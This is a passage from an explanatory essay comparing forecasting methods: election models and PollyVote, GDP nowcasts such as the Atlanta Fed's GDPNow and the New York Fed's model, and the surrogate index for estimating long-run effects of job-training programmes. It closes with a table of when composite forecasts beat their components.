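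Some models that used no polls of voting intentions did better still. Enns and colleagues used presidential approval and economic conditions in each state to forecast 226 electoral votes for Harris, exactly the number she won. PollyVote forecast 276. But Saeki's model, which Graefe puts in the same category as that of Enns and colleagues, forecast 318. Forecasters had no obvious way to know which of these models to trust.

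### Estimating GDP before the official figure

The first official estimate of US GDP growth comes out about four weeks after the quarter ends. Until then, economists can estimate the current quarter's growth with a nowcast, which uses monthly indicators such as retail sales, industrial production and foreign trade. The official figure is the direct measurement, the indicators are proxies, and past quarters are the calibration set. Some of the indicators are also used to calculate GDP, so they are partly direct measurements.

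In 2008 Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small published a method for combining many indicators released on different dates. It summarises them in a few common factors, estimates how GDP growth has moved with those factors, and predicts the indicators that haven't been released. A new release changes the nowcast only if it differs from the prediction. For example, if the model predicted that retail sales would grow by 0.5%, they grew by 0.1%, and each point of surprise changes the GDP nowcast by half a point, the nowcast falls by 0.2 points.

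The New York Fed's nowcast works this way. The Atlanta Fed's model, GDPNow, forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up, as the official statisticians do. Both can be compared with surveys of economists, which are averages of many forecasts. The next table compares GDPNow's average error with that of the Wall Street Journal survey, using figures from *GDPNow and Then* and the Atlanta Fed's *Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during Pandemic* (2022). The periods in the first two rows overlap.

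| Period | GDPNow | Survey of economists |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | 0.56 points | 0.60 points |
| Five and a half years before the pandemic | About 0.5 points | About 0.5 points |
| Start of the pandemic to early 2022 | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |

GDPNow, a mechanical model, was about as accurate as the economists in calm periods and slightly less accurate in the pandemic. The Atlanta Fed found that it was fairly accurate in the second and fourth quarters of 2021 largely because errors in different components of GDP happened to offset each other.

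A simpler benchmark is to forecast the historical average growth rate every quarter. In expansions, the New York Fed's model has at best roughly matched this benchmark, because growth stays close to its average. In recessions, the model's mean squared error has been about 90% lower than the benchmark's. A nowcast is therefore most useful when growth is unusual, even though its errors are larger then.

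GDPNow and the surveys had similar average errors but sometimes disagreed considerably. In five of the 19 quarters in the 2016 comparison, GDPNow forecast growth below 0.5%, while the survey's lowest forecast for any of those quarters was 1.3%. An equal average of the two would have had an error of at most 0.58 points, and less if the official figure sometimes fell between them. The gain from averaging is probably limited, since the economists can look up GDPNow before answering.

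The models' forecasts can also differ widely. On 24 March 2025, GDPNow's forecast of first-quarter growth was −1.8%, while the St. Louis Fed's model forecast 2.25% and the New York Fed's 2.72% (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Part of the gap came from a surge in gold imports, which GDPNow subtracted from GDP even though official GDP leaves out gold bought as an investment. The first official estimate was −0.3%. The average of the three models, about 1.1%, was slightly closer to it than GDPNow and much closer than the other two. For forecasters who knew about the gold, correcting the faulty proxy was a better option than averaging.

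The Atlanta Fed did this with a gold-adjusted version, which went live on 6 March. The accuracy analysis in its *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) uses the adjusted forecasts from 26 February, eight days before they were available. The bank discloses this, but the forecasts for those eight days weren't made in advance.

### Long-run effects from short-run outcomes

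A trial of a job-training programme may need many years to show whether participants keep their jobs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate the long-run effect from short-run outcomes in three steps:

1. In a group of people with both short-run and long-run results, estimate the average long-run outcome for each pattern of short-run outcomes.
2. Use this relation to predict the long-run outcome of every participant in the new trial. The prediction is the surrogate index.
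3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

Suppose 60% of people who find work in the first 18 months have a job years later, compared with 30% of those who don't. If a programme raises the share who find work early from 40% to 50%, the index gives a long-run effect on employment of 10% × 30, or 3 percentage points.

With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points for the direct estimate of that effect and about 0.7 for the index, ignoring uncertainty in the 60% and 30%. The index is more precise because it leaves out everything that happens to people later for reasons unrelated to their early employment.

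The method needs three assumptions. The trial must assign people at random. The relation between early and later outcomes must be the same in the trial as in the group used to estimate it. The early outcomes must also capture the programme's whole effect on later outcomes, so that among people with the same early employment record, treatment makes no further difference.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. The index gives 3 points even when the true effect is different. The true effect is 5 points if the programme also teaches skills that raise later employment by 2 points regardless of early work. It may be zero if the programme places people in temporary jobs that lead nowhere, and it could even be negative, as in the surrogate paradox. The standard error of 0.7 points doesn't account for this bias. In this example, the index has a lower mean squared error than the direct estimate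 as long as its bias is below about 2.1 points.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised job-training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and seven and a half years sooner. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those of the direct estimate, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants. But the nine-year results already existed, so this wasn't a true forecast. The paper also describes ways to check the assumptions using additional outcomes. For example, researchers could predict the effect in year three from the first six quarters and compare it with the actual effect before relying on the index for year nine.

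*Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data* tested the method more broadly, on nine randomised trials in developing countries. The index was more precise than the direct estimates but tended to underestimate the effects, possibly because programmes have benefits that the short-run outcomes miss, as in the skills example.

A hidden cause such as motivation can also link early and later outcomes, as heart damage linked extra heartbeats and deaths in the earlier example. A programme that helps less motivated people find early jobs will then raise their later employment by less than the index implies. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show that the standard method fails in such cases. They propose using other variables as stand-ins for the hidden cause, and apply this method to Job Corps, a US training programme for young people. The method needs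 good stand-ins, which researchers may not have.

### When the composite won

| Case | Result for the composite | Forecast made in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Polls, experts and fundamentals, 2004 and 2016 | Beat all three | Components yes, combination no |
| Polls, experts and fundamentals, 2008 and 2012 | Beat the worst source but not the best | Components yes, combination no |
| PollyVote, average of 2004–2020 | Beat every component | Only 2020 with the revised method |
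| PollyVote, 2016 | Lost to both polls and econometric models | Yes |
| PollyVote, October 2024 | Beat polls, lost to models | Yes |
| GDPNow, before the pandemic | About level with economists | Yes |
| GDPNow, 2020 to early 2022 | Slightly worse than economists | Yes |
| Surrogate index, California | More precise than the direct estimate, and much earlier | No |
| Surrogate index, nine development trials | More precise, but too low on average | No |

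The election composites beat both polls and fundamentals when the two erred in opposite directions. When every source erred in the same direction, the composite could beat only the worse ones. In 2016, PollyVote was less accurate than both polls and econometric models because it also averaged in markets, experts and index models with larger errors. In the GDP and job-training cases, by contrast, the direct measurement didn't exist yet when people needed an answer. The proxies' main advantage was speed, and their accuracy depended on whether the old relation between proxy and target still held.
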